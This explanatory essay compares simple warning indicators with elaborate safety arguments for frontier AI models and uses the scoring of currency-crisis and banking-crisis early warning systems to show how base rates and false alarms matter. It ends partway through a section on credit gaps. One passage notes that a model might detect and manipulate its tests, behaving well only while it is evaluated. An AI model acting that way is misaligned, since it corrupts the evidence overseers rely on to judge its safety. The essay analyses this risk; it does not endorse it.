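# Simple Warning Indicators and Elaborate Safety Arguments for Frontier AI Models

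## What warning indicators and safety arguments are, and how to score them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Most of them have written down, before testing, how much ability would call for stronger protections. Sometimes a result crosses that threshold, but the staff who know the model best believe it is safe. They may think the test was too easy, or that a model that can answer exam questions about viruses would be little help in a laboratory. The developer can then act on the result by tightening security, restricting who may use the model or delaying the release. Alternatively, it can explain why it thinks the result does not mean danger and carry on as planned.

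Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows both responses. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the levels of ability it regards as critical, so that its staff have notice before a model gets there. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the staff assess its distance from the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually centres on protective measures. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That can be reasonable, since a badly placed threshold produces alarms about harmless models, but the same procedure would also let a company dismiss a correct alarm. A single case rarely shows which has happened, so it helps to know how often alarms of that kind turn out to be right, and how often people write equally convincing reassurances about systems that later fail.

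### Indicators and thresholds

A warning indicator is a single measured quantity that tends to change before harm occurs. For an AI company, it might be the number of hacking exercises, out of forty, that a model completes without help. The threshold is the value, fixed in advance, beyond which the indicator counts as an alarm, such as twenty exercises. Economists have used the same method to watch currencies. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998) tracked quantities such as exports and treated any value past its threshold as a warning that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. Without a time limit, nobody could call an alarm false, because the crisis might still come.

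AI developers' thresholds are usually looser than this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. It was published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' own risk assessments. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk. Most of the companies do not lean heavily on numerical test scores, though xAI and Magic do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable tiers of risk.

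Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

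No instrument measures a quantity like that directly, so staff have to infer it from test scores and expert opinion, and the question can remain unsettled for weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Applying a capability threshold stated in words therefore already requires some argument, which a score on forty exercises mostly avoids. But the score is crude, because a result of twenty out of forty may have little to do with what an attacker could achieve.

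### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety argument is any reasoned case that a system's risk is acceptable. It can be a one-page memo: the model passed 24 of the 40 exercises, but all 24 involved flaws that had been public for years, and it failed every exercise on current software, so it would be of little use against a defended target.

A safety case is the formal version. It starts from a top claim about one system in one setting, and its authors break that claim into subclaims and tie each subclaim to evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965, and describe its spread to fields that include carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. For an AI model the top claim might be that this model, offered through this chat product with these filters, does not make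 a serious cyberattack significantly more likely. Three subclaims could support it:

- The model cannot find new flaws in hardened systems by itself. The evidence is the hacking exercises.
- The filters stop people from using it for parts of the job. The evidence is the record of testers who tried to get round them.
- Outsiders cannot easily steal the model and remove the filters. The evidence is a security audit.

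Such a layout lets someone who doubts the conclusion ask which subclaim is weak or missing. It also exposes gaps between evidence and claim. For example, Feakins and colleagues object to one published template that rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on test evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

Google DeepMind (2025) defines a safety case more briefly, as an "assessable argument" that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google now asks for a safety case once a model reaches a critical level, and it concedes that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

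Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on argument more openly. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, its own assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether it is adequate. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version also omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. It also requires outside review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the company's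 board, asks for it, though that review may stay private. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the added transparency, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". Any method of scoring should account for the fact that the people who write the argument usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

Engineers of older dangerous systems use both warning indicators and safety arguments, but for different purposes. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how a few rough external measurements can protect a system whose insides nobody monitors closely. A vet checks an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate. Operators of a nuclear reactor watch a handful of flows, temperatures and pressures, and a separate protection system can step in when one of them leaves its safe range. Setting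 that range beforehand takes a tested understanding of the system and a structured argument built on it. Engineers have that understanding for aircraft and reactors, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is still missing for the learned models inside AI systems. An AI developer's indicator thresholds and safety arguments therefore rest on the same thin knowledge, so neither should be trusted by default when they disagree.

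### Counting alarms

*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) lays out the standard way to score an indicator. Edison, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, was testing warning systems for currency crises. The method sorts every month by whether the alarm sounded and whether a crisis followed within the chosen period. In an invented record of 1,000 months, 100 came shortly before a crisis and 900 were calm. The alarm sounded in 40 of the 100 pre-crisis months and 90 of the 900 calm ones.

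| | A crisis followed | No crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A = 40 (correct alarm) | B = 90 (false alarm) |
| **No alarm** | C = 60 (miss) | D = 810 (correct silence) |

The usual score is the noise-to-signal ratio, the share of calm months in which the alarm sounds divided by the share of pre-crisis months in which it sounds:

noise-to-signal = [B/(B+D)] / [A/(A+C)]

Here the alarm sounds in 90 of 900 calm months (10%) and 40 of 100 pre-crisis months (40%), so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A lower ratio is better. An indicator that never gives a false alarm scores 0, while one that sounds in the same share of calm and pre-crisis months scores 1 and carries no information.

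An indicator can have a good ratio and still miss many pre-crisis months. Suppose someone moves the threshold so far out that the alarm sounds in only 5 of the 100 pre-crisis months and 5 of the 900 calm ones. The ratio falls to 0.11, less than half what it was, but the alarm is now silent in 95 of the 100 pre-crisis months. Edison therefore also reports the share of crises before which the indicator sounded at least once. False alarms worsen the ratio and missed crises lower this second score, so the same indicator can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on the other.

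An alarm's success rate also depends on whether it is counted per crisis or per month. With a window of 24 months, four crises produce 96 pre-crisis months. An alarm that sounded for one month before each crisis would catch all four, a perfect result on the second score, but would sound in only 4% of the pre-crisis months. Anyone who quotes a success rate should say which unit it uses.

### What an alarm means depends on the base rate

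A decision-maker wants to know the chance of a crisis once the alarm has sounded. That chance is A/(A+B), the share of alarms that are correct, and the ratio alone does not determine it. In the example, 40 of 130 alarms are correct, or 31%. More than two in three are false, even though the indicator is four times as likely to sound before a crisis as in calm.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs overall. In the example it was 10%. Suppose instead that only 10 months in 1,000 precede a crisis, a base rate of 1%. The same indicator sounds an alarm in 40% of those 10 months, which makes 4 correct alarms, and in 10% of the 990 calm months, which makes 99 false ones. The chance of a crisis after an alarm is now 4 in 103, or 3.9%, although the indicator's ratio is still 0.25.

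A short derivation covers both cases. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Before the alarm, the odds of crisis are the pre-crisis months over the calm months, (A+C)/(B+D). After the alarm they are A/B. But A is the number of pre-crisis months times the share of them in which the alarm sounds, and B is the number of calm months times the corresponding share for calm months. Dividing one by the other gives

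odds after the alarm = prior odds / noise-to-signal ratio

With a base rate of 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Dividing by 0.25 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. With a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same division gives 4 to 99, or 3.9%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, in a form that suits alarms.

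Real data show the same pattern. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, scored a set of indicators against 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. Stock prices had a ratio of 0.46 for both kinds of crisis. A currency crisis followed a stock-price alarm 47.6% of the time, and a banking crisis followed 23.4% of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from the base rates, which were about 29% for currency crises and 12% for banking crises. Putting these rates and the ratio into the formula gives 47% and 23%.

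Those base rates look high because a country usually enters the data only if it has had at least one crisis, as Edison notes, and because the long window before each crisis takes up a large share of the months on record. A base rate is specific to its sample and window, so anyone who applies it to a new country or a new technology is assuming that it holds there too.

Much of the disagreement about AI is probably about how likely a model is to be dangerous before it is tested. Suppose two people accept the same test and the same ratio of 0.25, but one believes that a tenth of models at this level would be dangerous and the other believes that one in a thousand would. After the alarm, the first should put the danger at 31% and the second at 0.4%. They may argue for a long time about the quality of the test even though they agree on it.

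### Scoring an argument that explains the alarm away

Explaining an alarm away means giving a reason why it does not indicate danger this time. Such an argument is evidence, and the same arithmetic applies to it. Its strength depends on how much more often people can produce an equally persuasive argument when the system is safe than when it is dangerous.

Suppose the 130 alarms in the earlier example concern AI models, of which 90 are safe and 40 are dangerous. Suppose also that developers would produce an equally persuasive safety argument for 90% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones. That makes 81 arguments for safe models and 24 for dangerous ones. When a model has both an alarm and a persuasive argument, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 24 in 105, or 23%. This is lower than the 31% chance given the alarm alone, but still more than twice the base rate of 10%.

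The percentages are invented, but a figure as high as 60% for dangerous systems is not absurd. The people who write a safety argument are skilled, know the system better than any reader does, and choose which evidence to present. They can also be right on every point they cover and still miss the most important one. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its stated safety requirements. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A safety argument that leaves out such a hazard can look just as thorough as one for a system that has no such hazard.

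The table shows how the result changes with the share of dangerous models that would receive an equally persuasive argument, while the share for safe models stays at 90%.

| Dangerous models with an equally persuasive argument | Chance of danger after alarm and argument |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 2% | 1% |

A safety argument cancels the alarm, returning the chance that the model is dangerous to the base rate of 10%, only if an argument like it could be written about fewer than a quarter of dangerous models. To bring the chance down to 1%, the argument must be nearly impossible to write about a dangerous model. Length and technical detail help only if they make the argument harder to produce when it is false. If the same team could have written the same hundred pages about either a safe or a dangerous model, the chance stays at 31%.

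On these numbers, failing to find a persuasive argument is more informative than finding one. Developers find no persuasive defence for 9 of the 90 safe models and 16 of the 40 dangerous ones, so 16 of the 25 models that set off the alarm and have no persuasive defence are dangerous, or 64%. A company that wants to learn from the exercise should record the arguments its staff tried and gave up on. Outsiders can also help by reducing the share of dangerous models that get a persuasive defence, so it makes sense that Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and says they should have their own reasons to be candid.

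The calculation applies the 90% and the 60% to models that have already set off the alarm. This assumes independence, meaning that among safe models the alarm makes a persuasive argument neither easier nor harder to produce, and that the same holds among dangerous ones. The assumption can fail in several ways, which do not all bias the result in the same direction.

Pressure to release a model can weaken a safety argument, because people look for reasons to discount an alarm that threatens the release. A long enough search may turn up something persuasive for nearly every model. If the 60% rises to 90%, the argument provides no evidence of safety. The argument is also weaker when its evidence shares a flaw. If a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves well because of it, all the reassuring results become unreliable at once, so five of them might count as only one. Anthropic warns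 in its policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, and asks analysts of the most capable systems to consider whether this makes much of their key evidence suspect.

In other cases the argument deserves more credit than the calculation gives it. Suppose the alarm went off because the test answers had leaked into the model's training data, and the staff can demonstrate the leak. Staff won't often have such a specific explanation. Say they have one after 30% of false alarms and 3% of correct ones. That gives 27 safe models and about 1 dangerous one, so the chance of danger falls to roughly 4%. An argument that identifies a checkable fault in the measurement can outweigh the alarm, but general reasons for confidence in the model, which someone could have written before the test, mostly cannot.

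### When to act

The probability of harm alone does not determine whether to act, because acting also causes losses. The standard rule is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would avert, exceeds the loss that acting would cause. The break-even probability is therefore the loss caused divided by the loss averted.

Suppose that a delay costs a developer $50 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion if the model is dangerous. The developer should then delay if the probability of danger is above 5%. It should delay at 31%, and still delay after the argument lowers the probability to 23%. With the lower base rate, the probability after the alarm is only 3.9%, so the developer should go ahead. Changing the base rate therefore changes the decision in this example, while hearing the argument does not. An argument that lowers the probability from 31% to 23% can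 change the decision only if the loss averted is between about 3.3 and 4.4 times the cost of delay. Below that range the developer should go ahead with or without the argument, and above it the developer should delay either way.

Under the rule, the loss that counts is the one that a single company's action would avert, not the full loss from an AI catastrophe. The enormous size of that possible loss therefore doesn't justify acting on every alarm. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add protections while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The loss averted could then be small or even negative, and no alarm, however reliable, would justify pausing alone. Google likewise holds that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

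The objection is strong against a long unilateral pause, but much weaker against less burdensome steps that reduce the danger from the developer's own model whatever its competitors do, such as watching what the model does inside the company or making it harder to steal. Each measure has its own break-even probability, and for the less burdensome ones it can be low enough that even a poor alarm justifies them. OpenAI took roughly this approach in August 2026. While it could not yet say whether Astra was Critical, it tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an autonomous agent, and paused only internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

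No AI indicator yet has a measured noise-to-signal ratio for catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Cells A and C of the table are empty, so the share of pre-catastrophe periods in which the alarm sounded is zero divided by zero. The false-alarm rate is almost as hard to measure. When a developer responds to an alarm by adding safeguards and no harm follows, nobody can tell from the record whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked.

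Developers could count how often an alert is followed by a model reaching a critical level, rather than by actual harm. Google designs its alert thresholds to give notice that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company could record whether each model does so, and after enough models it could fill in all four cells. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August and its conclusion in September would make one entry in cell A, though the same company made both judgements. A ratio calculated this way would measure how well an early test predicts a later and fuller one, but not how often critical ability leads to catastrophe. Ratios measured against actual harm exist only in fields with enough recorded disasters, and the 87 currency crises that Reinhart and colleagues worked from are one of the larger sets.

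## Currency crises in the 1990s: the signals approach

Currency crises have been common enough for economists to check how well simple indicators predicted them and to compare those indicators with more elaborate models and professionals' opinions.

A currency crisis starts when many holders of a country's money try to exchange it for foreign currency at once. The central bank can defend the exchange rate by buying its own currency with its foreign reserves, or by raising interest rates so that people prefer to keep the currency. If the defence fails, the currency falls sharply, as the Mexican peso did in December 1994 and the Thai baht in July 1997.

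Reinhart and colleagues published their warning system in 1998, after the second of those crises but before the first full tests of whether anyone could have foreseen it. Economists call their method the signals approach. The system used monthly data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995: nine in Latin America, four in Asia, and seven others, including Denmark, Israel and Turkey.

### Defining a crisis and picking the indicators

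The system first needs a rule for what counts as a crisis. As Edison sets it out, the rule uses an index of the pressure on a currency each month:

pressure = % fall in the currency + w × % fall in reserves

The weight w is the standard deviation of the exchange-rate changes divided by that of the reserve changes, which keeps the more volatile series from dominating the index. A crisis is a month when the index is more than three standard deviations above the country's average.

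Suppose the exchange rate typically moves by 2% a month and reserves by 8%, so the weight on reserve losses, w, is 0.25. In a month when the currency loses 8% and the central bank loses 20% of its reserves, the index is 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 13. If the index has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.8, the crisis threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is 8.4, and this month counts as a crisis. The rule also counts attacks that a government fought off. If the currency holds steady but the central bank spends 40% of its reserves defending it, the index is 0.25 × 40 = 10, which is still above the threshold.

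The rule can miss earlier crises once a very large one raises the average and the standard deviation. Edison, who set the line at 2.5 standard deviations, counted five Malaysian crises in data up to 1995 but only one, in 1997, in data up to 1999.

Reinhart and colleagues chose 15 candidate indicators because economic theory linked them to crises and monthly figures were available. They measured most of them as a percentage change over twelve months. One exception is the real exchange rate, which compares the price of a country's goods with prices abroad. They measured it by its distance from its long-run trend, since a currency far above trend makes exports hard to sell. Another of the 15 indicators is the growth of the money supply relative to reserves, which shows whether each dollar of reserves has to cover more domestic money.

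The table lists five of the best indicators and the four worst, with the original results beside Edison's attempt to reproduce them. "Crises called" is the share of crises for which the indicator gave at least one signal in the 24 months before.

| Indicator | Ratio, original | Crises called, original | Ratio, Edison | Crises called, Edison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.19 | 57% | 0.22 | 44% |
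| Exports | 0.42 | 85% | 0.52 | 77% |
| Stock prices | 0.47 | 64% | 0.57 | 62% |
| Money relative to reserves | 0.48 | 80% | 0.54 | 63% |
| Output | 0.52 | 77% | 0.57 | 61% |
| Gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates | 0.99 | 86% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Imports | 1.16 | 54% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Bank deposits | 1.2 | 49% | 1.05 | 32% |
| Lending rate relative to deposit rate | 1.69 | 67% | 2.3 | 28% |

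A useless indicator can call a large share of crises. An alarm that sounded at random in 10% of months would sound at least once in 92% of 24-month windows (1 − 0.9^24), a higher share than any indicator in the table called. This is how the interest-rate gap could call 86% of crises in the original data with a noise-to-signal ratio of almost exactly 1. Real alarms tend to cluster in time, which lowers the share of crises they call. The real exchange rate sounded for long stretches before some crises and never before others. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, it ranked first of 21 indicators on noise-to-signal ratio and fifteenth on the share of crises called.

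The ranking of the top indicators is fairly stable, but individual results are less so. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, also reran the original sample and found that only 8 of the 12 indicators originally judged informative were still informative. The other four had noise-to-signal ratios above 1, while the original ratios were well below 1. Berg and Pattillo also could not match 14 of the crisis dates. They suspect that small revisions to the published statistics explain some of the differences.

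### Choosing a threshold

Because a 5% fall in exports may be ordinary in one country and alarming in another, Reinhart and colleagues expressed each threshold as a percentile of a country's own history. If the threshold for export growth is the tenth percentile, the worst 10% of months trigger a signal in every country, but the growth rate at that percentile varies. In Edison's example, exports have to fall by 0.8% over a year in Korea, 4.5% in Thailand and 6.5% in Mexico. A 25% loss of reserves would trigger a signal in Korea and Thailand, but Mexico's threshold is a loss of 49.5%.

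The economists Jason Furman and Joseph Stiglitz objected that this method favours false alarms in countries with a calm past, where even a small change is extreme by local standards. Berg and Pattillo replied with an analogy they credit to Stiglitz, that a doctor looking for illness may well ask whether a patient has lost weight rather than compare the weight with a standard chart. They also found no tendency for the method to predict too many crises in calm countries. But the method forces every country to produce the same number of alarms over its history, regardless of how sound its policies were.

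In an invented example of how the choice of percentile works, one indicator covers 300 months, of which 96 are pre-crisis and 204 are calm.

| The alarm sounds in the worst | Pre-crisis months with an alarm | Calm months with an alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of months | 12 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 10% of months | 21 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 15% of months | 28 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 20% of months | 34 | 26 | 0.36 |

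Reinhart and colleagues tested thresholds between 10% and 20%, pooling the counts from all their countries, and kept the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. Here that threshold is 10%, and the alarm is silent in 75 of the 96 pre-crisis months. A 5% threshold would have scored better despite being silent in 84 of those months, so only the lower limit on the search prevents the method from selecting an alarm that almost never sounds.

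The same thing happens in real data. In Edison's rerun, 9 of the 14 indicators ended up at the strictest threshold the search allowed. Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly... signals of currency crises*, extended the search to stricter thresholds, and for all eight indicators tested the lowest ratio lay between the 93rd and the 99th percentile. A threshold at the 99th percentile raises an alarm in about one month in a hundred. An AI developer that judged its thresholds mainly by how few false alarms they produced would also be drawn toward very strict ones.

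Bespalova prefers the threshold with the largest gap between the share of pre-crisis months in which the alarm sounds and the share of calm months in which it does. This rule never catches fewer crises than choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio of the second share to the first. If the first share is h and the ratio is r, the second share is h × r and the gap is h × (1 − r). The threshold with the lowest ratio has the largest value of 1 − r, so if it also had a larger h than the threshold with the largest gap, its own gap would be larger still, which is a contradiction.

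For the real exchange rate one month ahead, the gap between the share of crises caught and the share of calm months with false alarms is largest when the threshold is at the 73rd percentile. An alarm set there sounded before 45 of 76 crises (59%) and in 27% of calm months, a gap of 32 points. Within the original search range, the noise-to-signal ratio is lowest at the 89th percentile, where the alarm sounds in about 11% of months. Because no threshold has a gap above 32 points, an alarm set at the 89th percentile caught at most about 43% of the crises.

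But the looser alarm gives about 37 false alarms for every correct one, because only 1.22% of months in Bespalova's data came immediately before a crisis, and the alarm goes off in 59% of those months and 27% of the rest. A 24-month window produces far fewer false alarms, mainly because it counts an alarm as correct if a crisis comes within two years. The best threshold depends on who uses it. Bespalova suggests that a government, which can take cheap precautions and suffers badly from a missed crisis, should accept more false alarms than an investor, who gives up profits with each false alarm.

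### Forecasting the Asian crises

All the scores so far come from the same crises that the researchers used to set the thresholds. Berg and Pattillo ran an out-of-sample test on the crises that began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and Korea. They asked how well an analyst using the models available in late 1996 would have predicted those crises.

Berg and Pattillo used Kaminsky's single index, which adds up the indicators that are signaling, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. An indicator with a ratio of 0.25 counts for 4, and one with a ratio of 0.5 counts for 2. The estimated probability of a crisis at each level of the index is the share of past months at that level that preceded a crisis. Berg and Pattillo fitted the model to data up to April 1995, because an analyst working just before the Thai crisis could not yet know whether later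 months were pre-crisis months. They produced 460 monthly forecasts for 23 countries, covering May 1995 to December 1996. A crisis followed within 24 months in 122 cases.

| | Alarm at a probability above 25% | Alarm at a probability above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 31 | 5 |
| False alarms | 52 | 1 |
| Pre-crisis months with no alarm | 91 | 117 |
| Share of pre-crisis months called | 25% | 4% |
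| Share of alarms that were false | 63% | 17% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The higher cutoff would have been nearly useless despite its excellent ratio. At the lower cutoff, a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm. The overall rate was 27%. Berg and Pattillo found the difference statistically significant at the 5% level. However, their test treats the months as independent, and a country's forecast is mostly the same from one month to the next, so the evidence is weaker than 460 independent cases would provide.

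The system was also wrong about some countries. Throughout 1996 it gave Brazil and the Philippines a crisis probability above 30%, while Thailand and Indonesia stayed below 17%. Thailand, which had the worst crisis of 1997, ranked sixteenth of the 23 countries. Brazil did abandon its fixed exchange rate in January 1999, just too late for the 1996 alarms to count as correct. Still, the ranking accounted for 28% of the variation in crisis severity across the countries. When Berg and Pattillo added two measures that many economists already watched, the current account balance and the level of money relative to reserves, the share of pre-crisis months in which the system raised an alarm rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of alarms that were false fell from 63% to 60%.

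Edison's version, with more countries and indicators, gave a stronger warning about Thailand, where six indicators signalled a crisis in May and June 1997, although that was very late. Few indicators did so for Indonesia. At the end of 1996, the eight countries with the highest crisis probabilities were Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil, Colombia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Turkey and India. Edison reports that all but India later had some financial disruption. This scoring is generous, because it counts "persistent" economic difficulties as well as crises that met the formal definition.

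### Regressions and private banks' models

Berg and Pattillo tested two more ambitious models the same way. One was Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose's probit model, a regression that turns a weighted combination of variables into a probability. It used annual data from more than 100 developing countries and included variables such as the short-term share of a country's foreign debt. Its forecasts explained 11% of the variation in the 1997 rankings, which was not statistically significant.

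Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco built the other model to explain why the Mexican crisis of 1994 spread to some countries and not others. They argued that an overvalued currency and a lending boom did harm only where reserves were low and the economy was otherwise weak. Their equation explained 69% of the variation in the damage across 20 countries, but it fitted seven coefficients to those 20 observations. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, the best of several variants explained 5%. Tornell later published a modified version that fitted both episodes, but by then he knew the outcome in Asia. Two other IMF economists found that this version did poorly on the crises of 1998.

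The economic explanation behind that equation was detailed and plausible, and it passed its authors' checks on the data they had. This is a good reason to distrust an elaborate explanation of a few past cases until someone has tested it on new ones, but a weaker reason to distrust regressions in general. Berg and Pattillo also fitted a probit regression to the same data and crisis definition as the signals approach, and it generally forecast better, though Bespalova describes the improvement as slight. Berg and Pattillo found little evidence that risk jumps when an indicator crosses a particular threshold, but a threshold is still useful for deciding when to act.

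Banks also built models, usually to forecast a few months ahead. Goldman Sachs fed threshold signals into a probit regression with a three-month horizon. Edison thought the model's record was reasonable. It had signalled trouble in Brazil, Ecuador and Turkey, but had missed heavy pressure on the Colombian peso.

*Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) provides a fuller record, using forecasts that IMF staff had been tracking since 1999. The two private-sector models with short horizons generally did poorly. Of the two models with long horizons, one did well compared with guesswork, and the evidence on the other was unclear.

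Tracking forecasts as they are made avoids a problem that can affect even a careful test on old data. Osband and Van Rijckeghem (2000), in *Safety from Currency Crashes*, point out that output falls and the currency weakens after a crisis, which lowers any trend line fitted through the whole period and makes the months before the crisis look further above trend than they did at the time. Measured against such a trend, most Southeast Asian economies were clearly overheating before 1997, but nobody could have seen those deviations before the crises broke out. The real exchange rate, the best of the indicators, is especially prone to this error because it is measured as a deviation from trend.

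Different indicators also work better at short and long horizons. Bespalova measured how often an indicator had a worse reading in a month a fixed time before a crisis than in a calm month. Chance would give 50%. For losses of reserves, the figure was 71% one month before a crisis but only 54% at 24 months. For the real exchange rate, it was 66% at one month and 63% at 24. Four of the eight indicators, including output and credit growth, did not reliably separate the two kinds of month at any fixed horizon. Much of the system's ability to warn a year or more ahead may therefore come from the real exchange rate alone.

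### Credit ratings, bond spreads and analysts

Besides statistical models, a government in 1996 could look at what rating agencies, bond investors and currency analysts thought. In *Rating the Rating Agencies*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) scored *Institutional Investor* magazine's country credit ratings by the same method as the indicators, using 50 currency crises between 1979 and 1995.

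| | Noise-to-signal ratio | Currency crises called |
|---|---|---|
| *Institutional Investor* ratings | 1.05 | 31% |
| Average of the five best monthly indicators | 0.45 | 70% |
| Average of the three best annual indicators | 0.49 | 36% |

The monthly indicators signalled more crises than the ratings partly because they had more opportunities to do so. A monthly indicator has 24 chances to give a signal before a crisis, while these ratings came out twice a year. The annual indicators had even fewer chances and signalled only slightly more crises than the ratings did. The difference in frequency is less able to explain the ratios, and a ratio of 1.05 means that downgrades were about as common in calm periods as before crises. Moody's ratings did a little better, but a one-step downgrade raised the estimated probability of a currency crisis by only about one percentage point.

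The agencies can reasonably reply that they rate the chance that a government will default on its debt, not the chance of a currency crisis. Sweden, Norway and Finland all had currency crises in the early 1990s without any prospect of default. Defaults and currency crises go together much more often in poorer countries, so the ratings should predict currency crises better there. But when Reinhart and colleagues left out the industrial countries, the results hardly changed.

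The events of 1997 fit this pattern. Moody's downgraded Thailand's short-term government debt in September 1996 and cut Thailand's rating again in April 1997, but still rated the government's debt investment grade. Standard & Poor's reaffirmed Thailand's rating in April and again in June, a month before the baht collapsed, then lowered it in September. It did not downgrade Korea's government debt until late October.

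Financial markets gave little more warning. Investors who expect a currency to fall should demand higher interest to hold it, but the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates had a ratio of about 1 or worse in every version of the data. Surveys of currency traders' expectations did not help predict crises either. The review article *Early Warning Systems* cites several studies that found the same for bond spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

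The comparison with ratings partly favours the indicators, because the agencies published their ratings before each crisis, whereas the researchers chose the thresholds and the five best indicators after seeing which crises occurred. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo's record since 1999 is fairer, because the models also had to forecast without hindsight. In that record, the better long-horizon model still outperformed both agency ratings and private analysts' scores for the risk of a currency crisis. Neither comparison covers the private judgement of economists who follow one country closely, and Edison insists that the models cannot replace their work.

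The signals approach also produced many false alarms. In Berg and Pattillo's test, 52 of its alarms were false and 31 were correct. Some of the false alarms may have been warnings that a government heeded in time to prevent a crisis.

Osband and Van Rijckeghem suggest using simple thresholds to identify countries that are safe, rather than countries at risk. In data from 31 emerging markets, they looked for levels of economic health that no country had shown in the year before a crisis. If no country with reserves above three times its short-term debt had gone on to have a crisis within a year, for instance, they would class every month above that level as safe. Their thresholds covered 47% of the calm months, and they estimated the risk of a crisis within a year in such months at below 1%. A government could then concentrate on the other countries, although the first crisis in a supposedly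 safe country would show that the threshold was wrong.

The chance of a crisis was 37% after an alarm and 24% without one, and these are the figures that matter to a government deciding whether to act. Under the break-even rule, the alarm changes the decision only if the loss averted is between about 2.7 and 4.2 times the cost of acting. Precautions that cost less relative to the loss averted were worth taking in all 23 countries even without an alarm, and those that cost more were not worth taking even after one.

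## Credit booms before banking crises

In a banking crisis, banks can no longer supply the economy with credit because they have lost too much money or because too many depositors and lenders have withdrawn their funds at once. Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 crisis, have all said that such crises are largely unpredictable. The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger argued that crises grow out of lending booms. People borrow to buy houses and shares, their purchases push up prices, and the higher prices make further loans look safe. When prices fall, some borrowers cannot repay, and banks cut lending and sell assets, which lowers prices further. If Minsky and Kindleberger were right, growing debt should give some warning before banks are in trouble.

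### The credit gap

High debt alone is a poor warning, because credit tends to grow faster than the economy for decades as a country's financial system develops. The credit-to-GDP gap is a country's private debt as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If companies and households owe 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

Economists usually draw the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, which chooses the line that minimises

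Σ (credit − trend)² + λ Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises bends in the trend line. The number λ sets how heavily bends count, so a high value gives a nearly straight trend. The usual value for quarterly data is 1,600 for business cycles and 400,000 for credit. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, explain that the higher value suits a financial cycle about four times as long as a business cycle. The appropriate λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, which gives 4⁴ × 1,600 = 409,600, or roughly 400,000.

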